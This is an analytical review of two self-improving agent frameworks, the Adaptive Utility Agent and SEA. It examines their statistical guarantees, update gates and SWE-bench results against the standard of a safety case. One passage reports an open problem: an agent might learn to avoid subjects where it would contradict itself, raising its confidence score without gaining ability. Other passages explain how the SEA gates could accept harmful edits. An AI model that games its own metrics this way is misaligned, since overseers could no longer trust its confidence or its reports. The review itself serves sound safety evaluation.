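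### What Tota proves

In *Appendix B — Mathematical Foundations and Proofs*, Tota derives the weighted sum from five assumptions about how a utility score should behave. A second theorem shows that the running average is the best estimate of the agent's ability if that ability drifts randomly and all the noise follows a normal distribution. Tota acknowledges choosing the weight of 0.2 first and then working out the noise level at which it is optimal.

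A third theorem gives the value at which confidence settles on average:

C* = s̄·(1 − λμ)

Here s̄ is the average pass rate, λ is the size of the contradiction penalty, and μ is a multiplier that is larger in high-stakes fields. None of these theorems bounds the probability of an unsafe action.

Tota's example for surgery and aviation uses s̄ = 0.85, λ = 0.05 and μ = 10, which gives a confidence of 0.425. This is below the minimum of 0.95, so in the long run the agent would abstain. Tota presents this as the intended result for an agent that is not reliable enough, but with the same penalty, even an agent that passed every test would reach only 0.5. With these settings, the power company's drone would refuse to inspect pylons and would keep its distance from people that way.

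### What the 246 interactions are for

The framework retrains its models several times a day on pairs of better and worse answers. In safety-critical fields, a new version must match or beat the old one over at least 246 interactions before it takes over. Tota derives this number from a "power analysis on observed utility variance". The utility score has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the smallest change of interest is 0.005. The number matches a standard formula for sample size:

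(1.96 × 0.04 / 0.005)² ≈ 246

246 independent interactions give the average utility to within about 0.005, with 95% confidence. This is a reasonable way to detect that a new version is worse on average, but it can miss a rare disaster, because one interaction scoring 0 instead of 1 lowers the average by only 0.004.

If the power company treated the window as a safety test and saw no failures in the 246 interactions, the 3/n rule would show only that the failure probability is below about 1.2%. Tota associates inspection robots in hazardous zones with integrity levels SIL 2 and SIL 3. Even for occasional use, these levels would require about 300 and 3,000 trials without a failure, respectively. Tota does not claim that the 246 interactions establish any such rate.

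Some changes also skip the window. After a person reviews an error, the framework can immediately add a written correction to the instructions of every robot that meets the same situation. The review is a safeguard, but a correction that suits one site may be wrong at another, and the robots act on it before anyone has tested the changed agent.

*Autonomous Systems* includes a table that matches the framework's features to standards such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots and IEC 61508. Tota writes beneath it that the "mapping is not a compliance claim" and that full compliance would require a complete safety case with risk assessments and validation tests.

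Tota's *Results, Roadmap, and Open Questions* places validation for safety-critical use in the ninth and last phase of the project. It also lists as an unsolved problem that an agent might learn to avoid subjects on which it would contradict itself. The agent's confidence could then rise without any improvement in its abilities.

Tota recommends starting in shadow mode, in which the framework receives a robot's real data but controls nothing. The company could run the framework alongside the drone's existing software and compare each confidence score with what people on the ground saw. This would test the unproven link between confidence and safety without the framework putting anyone at risk.

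### How SEA admits changes

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, divides an agent into four layers. The bottom layer is a language model that never changes. The second is a small adapter that stores the agent's probability of picking each of several strategy instructions, such as making the smallest possible edit. The third, the harness, holds the prompt, tools, memory and step limits. The fourth contains controllers that decide which changes to the adapter and harness take effect.

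Keeping the model fixed makes each version of the agent easy to identify. In every round, each active controller issues a certificate. In SEA, this certificate is an audit record, not a proof, and it contains the controller's decision, the error budget used and various measurements.

The harness gate has the strongest statistical rule. It runs the current and edited versions on the same tasks and compares their rewards with an anytime-valid test, whose error bound holds whenever the test stops. The gate accepts the edit if:

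L − ε·W ≥ −0.02

L is the lower confidence limit for the average gain in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. W measures how much the edit changes the spread of rewards, and ε is a constant the developer chooses. The gate divides a total error budget of 5% among all the edits it will ever test. If every assumption holds, there is therefore at most a 5% chance that it ever accepts an edit that lowers the average reward by more than 0.02.

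This limit concerns reward rather than harm. SEA also scores each run by the best state the agent reached, so an agent that finds a good solution and then ruins it keeps the credit. That helps the agent learn which approaches are promising, but a safety measure has to record the worst state. SEA's method would score a drone flight by its widest clearance from a person, even if the drone later passed within two metres of them.

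The company could instead set the reward to 1 for a flight with no breach and 0 otherwise. The permitted loss of 0.02 would then allow a single update to add 20 breaches per 1,000 flights, and later updates could add more.

The gate is also too demanding for small experiments. With Sengupta's default settings and all 52 tasks in the study, the first edit would pass only if it raised the average reward by about 0.5. An edit that made no difference on average would need about 30,000 tasks to pass. When Sengupta ran this gate on its own, it accepted no edits.

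### Two certificates with weaker limits

Another controller is meant to stop the agent from forgetting how to do earlier tasks. It retests the agent on up to four of them and calculates an upper limit for the average loss of reward. By default, it accepts an update only if this limit is at most 0.1. With four tasks or fewer, the allowance for chance alone is at least 0.68, so the controller would have rejected every update. Sengupta raised the maximum to 1.1 for the live runs. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average loss cannot exceed 1, and a certified limit of 1.1 does not rule out any possible loss. The controller can still block an update if the measured loss is large.

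A third controller learns which strategy instructions work best. It accepts an update to its preference scores unless a test finds strong evidence that they have drifted too far from a fixed reference. The error budget therefore limits the chance of blocking a harmless update, but not the chance of accepting a harmful one. If the drone's update gate worked this way, a shorter test would be more likely to let an unsafe planner through, because there would be less time to find evidence against it.

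Sengupta says that the combined guarantees remain "open conjectures". The individual statistical methods have published proofs, but those proofs assume the data come from outside the agent. SEA's agent influences its own data, because each change affects which results it sees next. Sengupta adds that nobody can guarantee an estimate of ε made during operation.

### Results on 52 software tasks

Sengupta tested SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, nearly all from two Python projects, Django and Matplotlib. A task counts as solved if the agent's change fixes the reported fault and the project's existing tests still pass. For two models, a control run used the same surrounding software with SEA's algorithms switched off:

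| Model | Solved by the control | Solved with SEA | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 24 | 28 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 34 | 5 |

The control is good because it separates the effect of the algorithms from that of better prompts. SEA also kept the official tests for the final grading and guided the agent with tests that a model had written from the fault report. But Sengupta left the harness gate out of these SEA runs because one round of the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 minutes for all the other controllers together. The gains therefore provide no evidence about that gate's certificates.

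They are also weak evidence that SEA solves more tasks. When both systems attempt the same tasks, an exact two-sided sign test counts only the tasks where their outcomes differ. If SEA solved five tasks that the control missed, and the control solved none that SEA missed, the test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.06. For GLM 5.2, four gains and no losses would give p = 0.125.

Sengupta does not publish the paired outcomes, but other figures narrow the possibilities for GPT-5.5. Every configuration solved the same 17 tasks and failed the same 10, which leaves 25 with mixed results. Of those 25, the control must have solved 12 and SEA 17. SEA could therefore have had anything from 5 gains and no losses to 13 gains and 8 losses relative to the control, with p between 0.06 and 0.38. If neither model had any losses, the two models' nine gains combined would give p = 0.004, though their results are not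 fully independent because both models worked on the same tasks.

Another of Sengupta's runs suggests that chance can produce a gap this large. With only the harness gate on, GPT-5.5 solved 36 tasks, seven more than the control and two more than with the full set of algorithms. The gate had accepted no edits, so Sengupta concludes that the agent ran in the control configuration and had a lucky result. Extra attempts may also have helped, because SEA can keep a good solution from a version the gate rejects.

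SEA does show the value of testing a change before adopting it. When many of the agent's edits failed to apply, the obvious repair was to strip stray formatting marks from them. SEA tested this on 34 recorded failures and rejected it because it fixed none of them.

The main score measures success at software tasks, not safety. A change could fix the reported fault, pass every test and still send private data to an outside computer. The closest published measure of harm is the number of tasks in which the agent's change broke a test that previously passed. SEA had four such tasks and the control had three, so SEA showed no improvement on that measure.

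### The six parts of a guarantee

For each part of a guarantee, the table shows what is proved, tested, assumed or missing in the two frameworks, and the next useful evidence that would take the least effort to obtain.

| Part | Adaptive Utility Agent | Cheapest next evidence | SEA | Cheapest next evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Tested: the software package. Absent: a named robot | A full record of one robot's configuration, including written corrections | Tested: a fixed model with a recorded adapter and harness | A published log of every version in one run |
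| Property | Proved: the form of the utility score and where confidence settles. Absent: a limit on unsafe actions | One forbidden event, counted in shadow mode | Tested: tasks solved. Absent: a limit on harm | A check of the saved runs for one forbidden action |
| Environment | Tested: text questions. Assumed: that results carry over to robots | A replay of labelled recordings from one site | Tested: 52 tasks, nearly all from two projects | The same agent on tasks from other projects |
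| Probability | Absent | A comparison of confidence with outcomes, then 300 clean trials to support a failure rate below 1% | Assumed: a 5% error budget for harness edits. Absent: a probability of harm | The paired outcomes, then repeated runs of SEA and the control |
| Duration | Absent: the 246 interactions only compare versions | A stated number of operating hours, with a new count after each update | Assumed: the budget covers endless edits. Absent: a limit on their combined losses | A comparison of the latest version with the original |
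| Assumptions | Assumed: confidence falls when the agent is wrong | Recordings with hidden people, to see whether confidence falls | Assumed: the statistical methods still work when the agent shapes its own data | Deliberately harmful edits, to count how many the gates accept |
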